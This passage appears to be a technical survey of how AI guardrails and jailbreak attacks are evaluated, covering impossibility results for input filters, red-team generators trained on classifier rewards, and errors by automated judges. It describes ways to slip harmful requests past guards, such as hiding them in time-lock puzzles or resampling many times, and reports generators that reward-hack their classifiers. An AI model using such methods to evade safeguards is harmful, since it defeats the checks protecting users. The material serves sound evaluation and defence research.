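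That theorem holds, but the combined statement is unprovable only because of the part about complexity. Under a policy that permits everything, compliance is trivial to prove, yet the combined statement is still unprovable. So the theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that some complex compliant cases are impossible to certify as compliant. Even if it did, the verifier would be failing to approve acceptable cases, which for a guard are false alarms rather than misses.

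NIST's claim could still be true of every guard that anyone would want to use. Vassilev also cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate, and I find that better evidence for the claim than the theorem is.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger argument, because it directly addresses whether a guard can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The argument assumes that the guard runs much faster than the main model and has no access to the main model's weights. It also assumes that there are many different innocent prompts and that the guard lets innocent prompts through with high probability, which rules out a guard that blocks everything. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These seal a message cryptographically so that opening it takes a set amount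 of computation, with no shortcut.

Under these assumptions, for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a method of writing prompts that can make it produce harmful output, and no guard that fast can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The method puts the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the guard doesn't. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 1% would therefore miss about 99% of these prompts. The attacker also wouldn't need to search for such a prompt, since writing one takes about as long as writing an innocent one.

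The theorem, however, is about a model built for the purpose, which looks for a hidden puzzle in its prompt and carries out whatever it finds. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the work, that this behaviour may be contrived. They argue that an outside body, such as a regulator, may want a filter that works for any model without looking inside it, and that one counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. I think that's right, but it leaves open whether a particular guard in front of a particular commercial model can be bypassed in this way.

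The theorem establishes that, for some models, a safety system that uses less computation than the model it protects will have holes. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result as applying to any such system, whatever the model.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers guards that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the guard uses more computation than the model. They construct both the model and the measure of harm so that recognising the harm takes more computation than the guard has available. A practical example might be a business plan whose damaging consequences are hard to foresee. The theorem is less relevant to a guard that looks for readable instructions for making a weapon, and Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

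### Existence and the cost of search

Even if some prompt defeats a given guard, an attacker still has to find it, which can be anywhere from trivial to hopeless. In Lowd and Meek's example of a hopeless case, the filter passes exactly two messages, and the attacker has one and wants the other. Only a lucky guess or a brute-force search will find the second message. With 50 on/off features there are about $10^{15}$ possible messages, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take roughly 36,000 years.

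Nobody could use that filter for real mail. A usable guard has to let through an enormous variety of harmless prompts, which gives an attacker many more places to look. Still, the example shows why proving that an attack exists can't replace measuring how hard it is to find.

Vassilev accepts this, and points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt. In its announcement, NIST advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have. Testers can check progress towards that goal by measuring how many queries an attack needs and how the chance of success grows with more attempts.

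The theorems also leave out the risk that queries will expose the attacker. An attacker who sends thousands of slight variations on one forbidden message is easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make the attacker's intentions easier to infer, but set the problem aside because they are studying the worst case.

### What changes when the filter reads language

The query counts for spam filters don't apply to language guards. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the filter's features and can submit any combination of them. Reflex-Guard's features are 384 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces a given combination. Nelson and colleagues describe the same obstacle for email, where every query has to be a real message. The efficient methods need a linear or convex filter, and there's no reason to expect a guard built from a language model to be either.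 They also assume that the filter is fixed and answers consistently, but operators update their guards, and some guards can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

Another difference is that once spam gets through the filter, it arrives as the spammer wrote it, while a prompt's value to the attacker also depends on how the main model responds.

The biggest problem is the cost function. For spam, counting changed words is a crude but reasonable measure of how much of the sales pitch survives. For requests in ordinary language, it can be badly wrong. Adding the four words "for my front door" to "How do I pick a lock?" turns it into a question about shopping. "What technique opens a pin tumbler without its key?" means much the same as the original but differs from it by 13 words (five removed and eight added). By word count, the shopping question is much closer to the original.

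Software can instead compare lists of numbers that represent meaning, such as Reflex-Guard's features. But two texts can be close because they share a subject, even if only one is a harmful request. The results of Nelson and colleagues also show that, even with the same features, the choice of distance measure can raise the number of queries needed from thousands to more than anyone could send.

Some requests have no single meaning for a rewrite to preserve. Vassilev gives the example of someone asking how people break the encryption systems that banks use, which could be a question about history, a topic for an academic discussion or a request for attack instructions. Rewriting it as a question about history removes the dangerous reading. Ball and colleagues face a related difficulty with filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. They assume that the rewriting preserves the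 meaning, and their theorem covers only edits from a permitted class.

Without an agreed distance, attack researchers usually have to rely on a judge. DARWIN uses a model to check whether a rewritten prompt still requests the original harmful goal. This check serves the same purpose as Lowd and Meek's cost function, but the model can be wrong. If a loop keeps only the prompts that pass both the guard and this judge, it will collect harmful prompts that the guard missed, along with prompts that the judge wrongly accepted as still requesting the original goal.

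## Attack generators trained on a classifier's verdict

A red team can train a language model to write attacks, using a classifier's verdict as the reward, instead of searching for one prompt at a time. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach.

Attack generators trained on a classifier's verdict tend to produce repetitive prompts. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that without the part of the reward that encouraged variety, its generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, including one that was little more than the words "would you" over and over. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a reward for novelty. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI team led by Alex Beutel also rewarded variety in 2024 and gave the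 generator a specific goal for each attack.

### One classifier, two opposite rewards

If the main model is under test, the classifier reads the model's response, and the generator earns a reward when the classifier flags it. If the guard is under test, the guard reads the prompt, and the generator earns a reward when the guard does not flag it. A model such as Llama Guard can fill either role. With $c = 1$ for a flagged text and $c = 0$ otherwise, the rewards for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ are

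$$r_{\text{model test}} = c(y), \qquad r_{\text{guard test}} = 1 - c(x)$$

The change of sign also changes which outcomes earn an undeserved reward:

| What happened | Reward when the main model is under test | Reward when the guard is under test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, correctly flagged | 1, deserved | 0 |
| Harmful text, missed | 0, although the attack worked | 1, deserved |
| Harmless text, wrongly flagged | 1, undeserved | 0 |
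| Harmless text, correctly left alone | 0 | 1, undeserved |

When the guard is under test, a better guard doesn't stop the generator from earning undeserved rewards, because every harmless prompt earns the full reward even if the guard never makes a mistake. This differs from testing the main model, where the generator can earn an undeserved reward only if the classifier makes a mistake.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft dealt with a similar problem on the defender's side when they trained an attacking model and a defending model together. They scored how far the defender's reply fulfilled the harmful goal, and a higher score raised the attacker's reward and lowered the defender's. A defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything, so they mixed in harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them. An attacker rewarded for passing a guard needs a similar safeguard,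 such as *DARWIN*'s check that each prompt still asks for something harmful.

### How little a rare pass teaches

A yes-or-no reward also works badly when passes are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a generator's prompts pass the guard. The chance that a batch of 64 contains at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$$

On average, the generator would have to write about 16 batches, or roughly 1,000 prompts, to get one batch with a pass in it.

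Information theory gives another way to measure the problem. If a share $p$ of prompts pass, the average verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when passes and blocks are equally common, but only about 0.011 bits when $p$ is 0.1%, because nearly every verdict is the block that anyone would have predicted. It takes about 88 such verdicts to supply as much information as one verdict at even odds.

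Some training methods can't use a batch of identical verdicts at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each attempt compares with the rest. The weight on attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group fails, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. With a single pass in a group of 64, the pass gets a weight of about 7.9 and each block about −0.13. One lucky prompt then dominates what the generator learns from the group, whether or not that prompt was harmful.

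In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker wrote a group of 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful goals. A judge decided whether each prompt had made the main model comply, and that decision was the entire reward. Early in training, about 4% of attacks succeeded and 39% of the groups contained both a success and a failure. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups were mixed.

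If all goals had been equally hard, about half of the early groups and nearly all of the late ones would have been mixed. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that successes clustered on the easier goals, so the attacker learned least about the goals where it always failed. At a success rate of 0.1%, it could have learned from only one or two of the 96 groups.

Bullwinkel and colleagues instead used scores between 0 and 1, and graded the attacker's prompt as well as the defender's reply. Before training, one of their attackers had a 0% success rate against GPT-4.1 on a held-out part of AdvBench, so a reward for success alone would have given it very little to learn from at first. After training, its success rate was 79.1%.

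Scores can also rank near misses, as in the earlier example of three blocked prompts. But a prompt is a near miss only if it still contains the harmful request, and a lower score from the guard under test may only mean that the prompt is less harmful.

### When the generator stops writing attacks

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a generator to write difficult examples for training a small guard, but the generator drifted from what it was asked to write. They asked it for either a safe or an unsafe prompt and treated the request as the correct label. The reward was the guard's loss, which grows as the guard gives that label a lower probability.

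The generator soon began to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. The examples that Ilin and colleagues print include a request for a research paper on green energy and the question "Can you show me how to do it myself?" If a generator writes the green-energy request when asked for something unsafe, the guard will correctly classify it as safe, but the training software will record a serious error because the prompt was wrongly labeled unsafe.

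This reward was a continuous score, so the problem isn't limited to bare verdicts. A score can even make it worse. Suppose a guard gives a truly harmful prompt a 40% chance of being unsafe and a harmless one a 1% chance. If both carry the label "unsafe", the losses are

$$-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.9, \qquad -\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$$

With a threshold of 50%, both prompts pass, so a yes-or-no reward would be the same for both. But the loss rewards the harmless prompt five times as much as the harmful prompt that the guard missed.

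Ilin and colleagues found the mismatch only when they read the generated prompts, after training the guard on them had failed to improve it as expected. On ToxicChat, a test set of messages from chatbot users, the guard's F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful messages caught) was 0.69 without the generated data. It fell to 0.57 when the guard was trained on prompts from a generator that had learned from difficult examples but not yet from the reward. The score was still 0.57 after the generator had one round of reward training, and it fell to 0.47 after a second round. Reward hacking therefore can't explain the first drop, though it may explain the second.

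The generator collapsed completely under less constrained training methods when its rewards lacked variety. The paper's examples of degraded output include long strings of hash marks mixed with the word "User". Such text contains nothing for a guard to block, so a count of passes would include it.

### More successes, fewer kinds of attack

Even if every success is real, rewarding only success does not encourage the generator to find a second kind of attack once one works. Tava measured the distance between attacks on the same harmful goal by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Over three training runs, the average distance fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of 26 test goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

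The successful attacks also became more alike during training. Requests presented as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes over the first three attacker updates and 63% over the last three. Between those two periods, total successes across the three runs rose from 541 to 5,616. The common practice of scoring success over eight attempts per goal would have hidden this change, because the trained attackers reached 100% in all three runs, and that score is the same whether an attacker uses eight ideas or one.

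The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to score as more similar on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, Tava found a loss of 28% to 32%. The decision to stop training also came after the results had started to show narrowing, which makes the statistical intervals somewhat optimistic.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of this narrowing. The attacker's range of attacks also narrowed against a defending model that never changed, and it did so sooner, so the narrowing did not depend on the defender learning to block all but a few attacks. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 50% of its original variety against the fixed defender and 89% against the learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%, respectively.

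The follow-up also found that, from the start of training, successful attacks were less varied than attempts overall. An attack that closely resembled an earlier success was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to work than other attacks. Training on successes therefore pulled the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks each time.

Late in training, more than 80% of the attacks in those two runs began with the same four words. Against the learning defender, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%, but the generator had mostly stopped writing the others. A tester who saw only its output would conclude that the model had one main weakness, although it had several.

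Tava ran each condition only once and used one judge, so the follow-up doesn't settle the cause. Both experiments rewarded the main model's compliance and did not test a guard. The reasoning should still apply to guards, because a repeated pass earns the same reward as a new one.

More detailed scoring doesn't automatically restore variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues used graded scores, and their attacker also settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Two techniques for keeping the generator's word choices varied did not solve this, because a generator can vary its words while keeping the same strategy. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain why the defenders they trained still failed on 24% to 26% of a set of "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreaks, but on only 5% to 8% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

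### What the classifier can't see

A generator can also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes experiments that used a hate-speech classifier as the reward for attacking two safety-trained chat models. Several training methods, including one with a novelty reward, exploited weaknesses in the classifier. The researchers then switched to Llama Guard for both the reward and the final evaluation. Llama Guard may well have been a better classifier, but any mistake it rewarded in training could also count as a success in the evaluation.

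Simple rules have the same weakness. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, first trained generators at NVIDIA with single detectors from the scanner garak as the reward. The attacks were usually simpler than those in their later experiments and more often exploited the reward. The malware detector used text patterns to find code in the reply. One attack that the paper lists as successful asked for a simple network-monitoring script, which plenty of legitimate administrators use, and the model supplied a basic traffic analyser with a warning about authorisation.

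Another detector looked for control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. It also counted codes that only change the colour of text, which Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge are usually much less of a problem. In both cases the detector correctly found its target, but the target was only a rough stand-in for harm.

### Naming the goal of each attack

Padmakumar and colleagues argue that a red team should name each harmful goal in advance and report success separately for each. A general safety classifier flags many kinds of content, from profanity to criminal advice. If profanity is the easiest to elicit, a generator could get all its rewards by eliciting profanity, and its overall success rate would be high even if it never tested the other categories.

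The main experiment used 15 goals for training, such as insults, threats and Windows product keys, and held back six others, mostly about code, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages. A large language model wrote a grading guide for each training goal, and a judge used the guide to decide which attacks earned the reward. For the held-out goals, garak's detectors decided whether an attack succeeded, and the generator had never trained on their verdicts.

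| Test | Who decided success | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 training goals | Language model with grading guides | 33.9% | 85% |
| 6 held-out goals | garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain was 51 percentage points on the training goals but 8.5 on the held-out ones. A version of the generator trained against another target reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. The smaller gains could mean that the generator's skills transfer poorly or that it had learned to satisfy the kind of judge used for the training goals. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the goals and the judge changed together. Scoring the training goals with garak's detectors, where a detector exists, would help distinguish between them.

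On some held-out goals, both the trained and the untrained generator had a success rate of zero. Padmakumar and colleagues traced this to the software that prepared the instructions, which had changed the goal so much that the generator was attempting one thing while the detector looked for another. Someone who saw only the zero could easily have concluded that the target was very safe.

When a guard is under test, the opposite mistake can happen if the goal changes into something harmless, because the pass rate then goes up and the guard looks weaker than it is. In both cases the test needs a written goal, and someone has to check that the prompt and the judge's criteria still match it.

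### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, go further and replace the single success rate with several measures. Most benchmarks use a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, instead start from a written policy, Llama Guard's 14 categories of unsafe content, and count any response that violates it. Alongside the success rate, they report three other measures:

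- Coverage is the share of categories in which more than 10% of the generated prompts succeed, after removing prompts that share too many word pairs with earlier successes.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category.
- Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, according to a small language model trained on real conversations.

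In these tests, a prompt counts as a success only if Llama Guard flags all five of the main model's responses to it. A prompt that produces a violation 80% of the time would meet this standard in only 33% of tests, and one that does so half the time would meet it in 3%.

The results below are for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Hu and colleagues started with an untrained generator and trained versions of it on different selections of successful prompts.

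| Generator | Categories covered, of 14 | Success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes, with a preference for natural wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for variety and natural wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

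The generator in the second row has the highest success rate, but it found fewer topics than the untrained one, and its prompts looked less like those of real users. Accepting a success rate 3.7 points lower almost doubled the number of topics, which is probably a good trade for someone looking for weaknesses to fix. A tester who wants to estimate how often real users will get harmful answers might care more about how closely the prompts resemble those of real users.

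The same paper reports success rates of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both models from 2024. Those figures can't be compared with the 21.1% in the table because they are shares of requests, whereas the table gives a share of prompts. For each of 200 fixed requests in HarmBench, the software wrote 1,000 prompts, tested them on smaller models and sent the best 30 to the target. A request counted as a success if at least one of those 30 prompts drew a harmful answer. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 96% of the time.

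The new measures still depend on the testers' choices. Hu and colleagues set the 10% threshold and the limit on shared word pairs by hand, and note that no setting is best for every purpose. The measures also depend on how Llama Guard classifies responses. Asking for five responses reduces the effect of chance, but if Llama Guard consistently mislabels some kind of harmless answer as a violation, it may do so all five times.

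### Checking passes before retraining a guard

Developers often train a guard on the attacks that succeeded against it. Unchecked passes then do more damage, because a harmless prompt labeled "harmful" trains the guard to block harmless prompts. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, treating every pass as a miss would have mislabeled 97% of the new training examples.

Several 2026 projects try to keep the labels accurate. *DARWIN* rewrites both harmful and harmless prompts so that the guard misclassifies them, then trains the guard on the rewritten versions with their original labels. Including disguised harmless prompts should make the guard less likely to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. But the original label is correct only if the rewriting preserved the prompt's intent.

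*CHILLGuard* (2026), a guard for Chinese text, gives each generated prompt a quality score, then uses that score, the true label and the guard's prediction to sort prompts into four levels of difficulty. It therefore judges whether a prompt is a useful hard example by the prompt's quality as well as by whether the guard's prediction matches the label.

Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's October 2026 SecWest talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, described a check on the finished guard. Automated agents attack a working guard, and only verified failures and wrongly blocked legitimate prompts go into retraining. The new version replaces the old one only if it still catches enough harmful prompts and its false alarms stay within a set limit. The limit on false alarms matters because a guard trained on mislabelled passes could look better on attacks by blocking more of everything. The published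 summary gives no results, but it mentions that large numbers of false findings from machines are difficult to sort through.

Real misses are hard to separate from harmless prompts when they make up a small share of the passes. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 passes are real misses, and a checker is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless prompts. It would confirm about 28 or 29 of the real misses, but it would also wrongly confirm 48 or 49 harmless prompts, so only 37% of the "verified" misses would be real.

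A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ilin and colleagues describe a vote among several language models that discards generated examples whose labels the majority rejects. Such a vote could catch a request about green energy mislabeled "unsafe". But models that come from the same developer or learned from the same data may share blind spots, so a person should still read a sample.

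### The case for a pass as a first screen

Despite these problems, a guard's verdict is quick and takes little compute. If a system never sends blocked prompts to its main model, a prompt can succeed only if it passes the input guard. In Chang and colleagues' test, only 48 of 1,440 prompts (3%) passed the input side and needed an answer from the main model. Discarding the rest saved work without losing any successful attacks on that system.

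A guard's verdict is also enough to measure its miss rate when people have already confirmed that the prompts are harmful and nothing rewrites them afterwards. The tester still can't tell from the verdict how many of the missed prompts would have led to a harmful answer.

The problem begins when the classifier's verdict is also used to reward the generator for new prompts. The generator can then start to write more harmless prompts while the pass rate rises, as in the 1,000-prompt example.

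A tester can check with little effort whether passing prompts still contain a harmful request by reading a random sample of them in each round. If 3 out of 100 do, the true share is likely to be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. That range is too wide to compare two similar guards, but it would show that in most passes the guard did not miss a harmful request.

Jailbreak-Zero's HarmBench test uses a screen in a safer way. Results from small models determine which 30 of 1,000 prompts are tried on the target, but an attack counts as successful only if the target itself gives a harmful answer. A poor screen could therefore make the testers miss a good attack, but it couldn't make a failed attack count as a success. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, human judges also checked the apparent successes.

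## Two audits of reported attack success

In most attack studies, an automated judge, not a person, reads the replies and decides which count as successes. The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. Two audits tested how reliable these rates are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when it makes sense to compare two success rates. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a judge had flagged as harmful, and found that most were harmless.

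Both audits concern replies from main models, not guards' verdicts on prompts. They still matter for guard testing because a tester needs a judge to find out whether a prompt the guard missed led to a harmful reply. Two of the four judges that Schwinn and colleagues examined, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3, are also guards.

### Success rates as estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, at Microsoft, compare an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Doctors use them to estimate survival rates among future patients.

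An ASR is likewise an estimate of the chance that an attack achieves a goal drawn from a larger population of harmful goals. To define that chance, a study has to specify what counts as success, which population of goals it covers, and what the attacker is allowed to do, including how many attempts are allowed. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another isn't fair, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack studies often make comparisons of this kind.

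Their argument applies only to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. A red team that wants examples of bad behaviour to fix can stop at one verified success and doesn't need an ASR.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example is generation exploitation, an attack Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how random the model's output is. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt.

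The two attacks got different numbers of attempts. Generation exploitation got 392 replies per goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single reply.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could come entirely from the number of attempts.

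Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG credit if any of 392 of its 500 candidate strings works. That would equalise the number of attempts but not the computation, because a step of GCG takes far more computation than generating a reply. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared attacks that used equal amounts of computation. They found that moving some of the computation from refining the prompt to drawing more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, or reached the same rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. So generation exploitation may well be the better attack for the computation it uses, but the published comparison can't establish that.

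Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with randomness.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that with little randomness, a model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful prompts and never with the other 80. The ASR is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. Now suppose that with more randomness, the model complies with each prompt one time in five. The ASR after one attempt is again 20%, but after 49 attempts it is almost 100%. The average reply is no more dangerous than before, but the model no longer has any prompts that it always refuses.

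The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini: ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write attack strings, and text augmentation, which scrambles letters and capitals at random. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per goal, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for text augmentation.

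A best-of-many rate is still legitimate, since attackers can retry. Feng and colleagues consider the rate after many attempts the better measure of real risk, and they offer a way to estimate it with little computation. If the chances of success on different goals follow a beta distribution, the share of goals still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many goals have a chance of success close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, about 40% of the goals unbroken after $N$ attempts would remain unbroken after $10N$.

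This method used 100 attempts per goal to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, had an average error of 12 points. But both methods predict the ASR as scored by the judge, including the judge's mistakes. For text augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B, that ASR was 98% with one judge and 88% with another.

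### Sending the same prompt 50 times

Sophisticated jailbreaks should at least beat repeatedly sending the original harmful request. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether this held in a large study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues tried each jailbreak about 50 times per goal but tried the unmodified prompts, their baseline, only once.

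Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model but one of the safest in the original comparison. They sent each of the study's 160 prompts 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, a very high randomness setting. The ASR was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best jailbreak on Llama 2 in the original study and less than 0.6 for most of the others.

The 0.83 is not directly comparable with those figures because the rerun used a different judge, which Huang and colleagues had trained. They had already found that this judge flagged some empty replies, which contained only a placeholder for an unknown word or an end-of-text marker, and they filtered such replies out.

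Small errors by the judge also add up over 50 attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless replies, and its mistakes were independent, a model that never said anything harmful would get an ASR of

$$1 - 0.965^{50} \approx 0.83$$

Real mistakes on the same prompt probably cluster, so the effect would be smaller than this. Nobody measured the judge's error rate in the rerun.

Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the 160 "harmful" prompts ask for nothing harmful. One prompt in the adult-content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy in force at the time, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as help with a chatbot for political advocacy.

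The rerun is therefore useful mainly as evidence that a jailbreak study needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. A method that reaches 0.6 in 50 attempts may do no better than an unmodified prompt sent 50 times. The rerun is poor evidence that resampling extracts harmful help on 83% of goals.

### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose now that the prompts are fine and every attack gets one attempt. The judge can still distort the comparison. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge recognises some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and these add $\text{TPR} \times a$ to the reported rate. It also wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, its false positive rate (FPR), and these add $\text{FPR} \times (1-a)$. The expected result is

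$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
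| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For System A, the sum is $0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$. For System B, it is $0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. A reader would conclude that System B is less safe, and a larger test would make the reader more confident. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this mistake, and neither does checking that its overall accuracy is the same for both.

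Judges behave differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

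The same problem affects comparisons between attacks, because each attack changes the replies in its own way. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters can produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in style could also hide harm, raising a judge's miss rate by as much as 0.24.

### When real successes are rare

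False positives distort the reported success rate most when attacks rarely succeed, as is usually the case with a good guard. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and the judge's precision (the share of flagged attempts that really succeeded) is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

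If a better guard then cut the true rate to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only to about 5.1%. This tenfold improvement would look small because nearly all of the reported rate was already judge error.

A judge can come close to this even when it catches almost every real case. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall (the same as TPR) of 0.95 to 1.00 but a precision of only 0.50 to 0.69.

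The same judge's precision also changes with the share of replies that are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark on 596 replies labelled by people and found a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The published figures imply that 270 of the replies were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the other 326. If only 5% of the replies had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.24.

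False positives also add up over retries, so a study that reports the best of many attempts needs a much more precise judge than one that allows a single attempt.

### Correcting a reported rate

Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, and Schwinn and colleagues use the same correction. In the example with 10,000 attempts, this gives $5.85\% \times 15.4\% = 0.9\%$, close to the true 1%. For the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, the correction lowers the reported rate by about 16%.

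This correction removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed, so it gives $\text{TPR} \times a$ rather than $a$. In the example of the two equally safe systems, the corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.45, so a false difference remains.

Multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision can also move the rate in the wrong direction. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the general-purpose models that Gao tested as a judge, had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.174. It flagged about 8% of the replies, while people found 45% of them harmful. Multiplying by precision would lower the 8% further, although it was already far too low.

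Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses both error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and it comes from solving the judge-error formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

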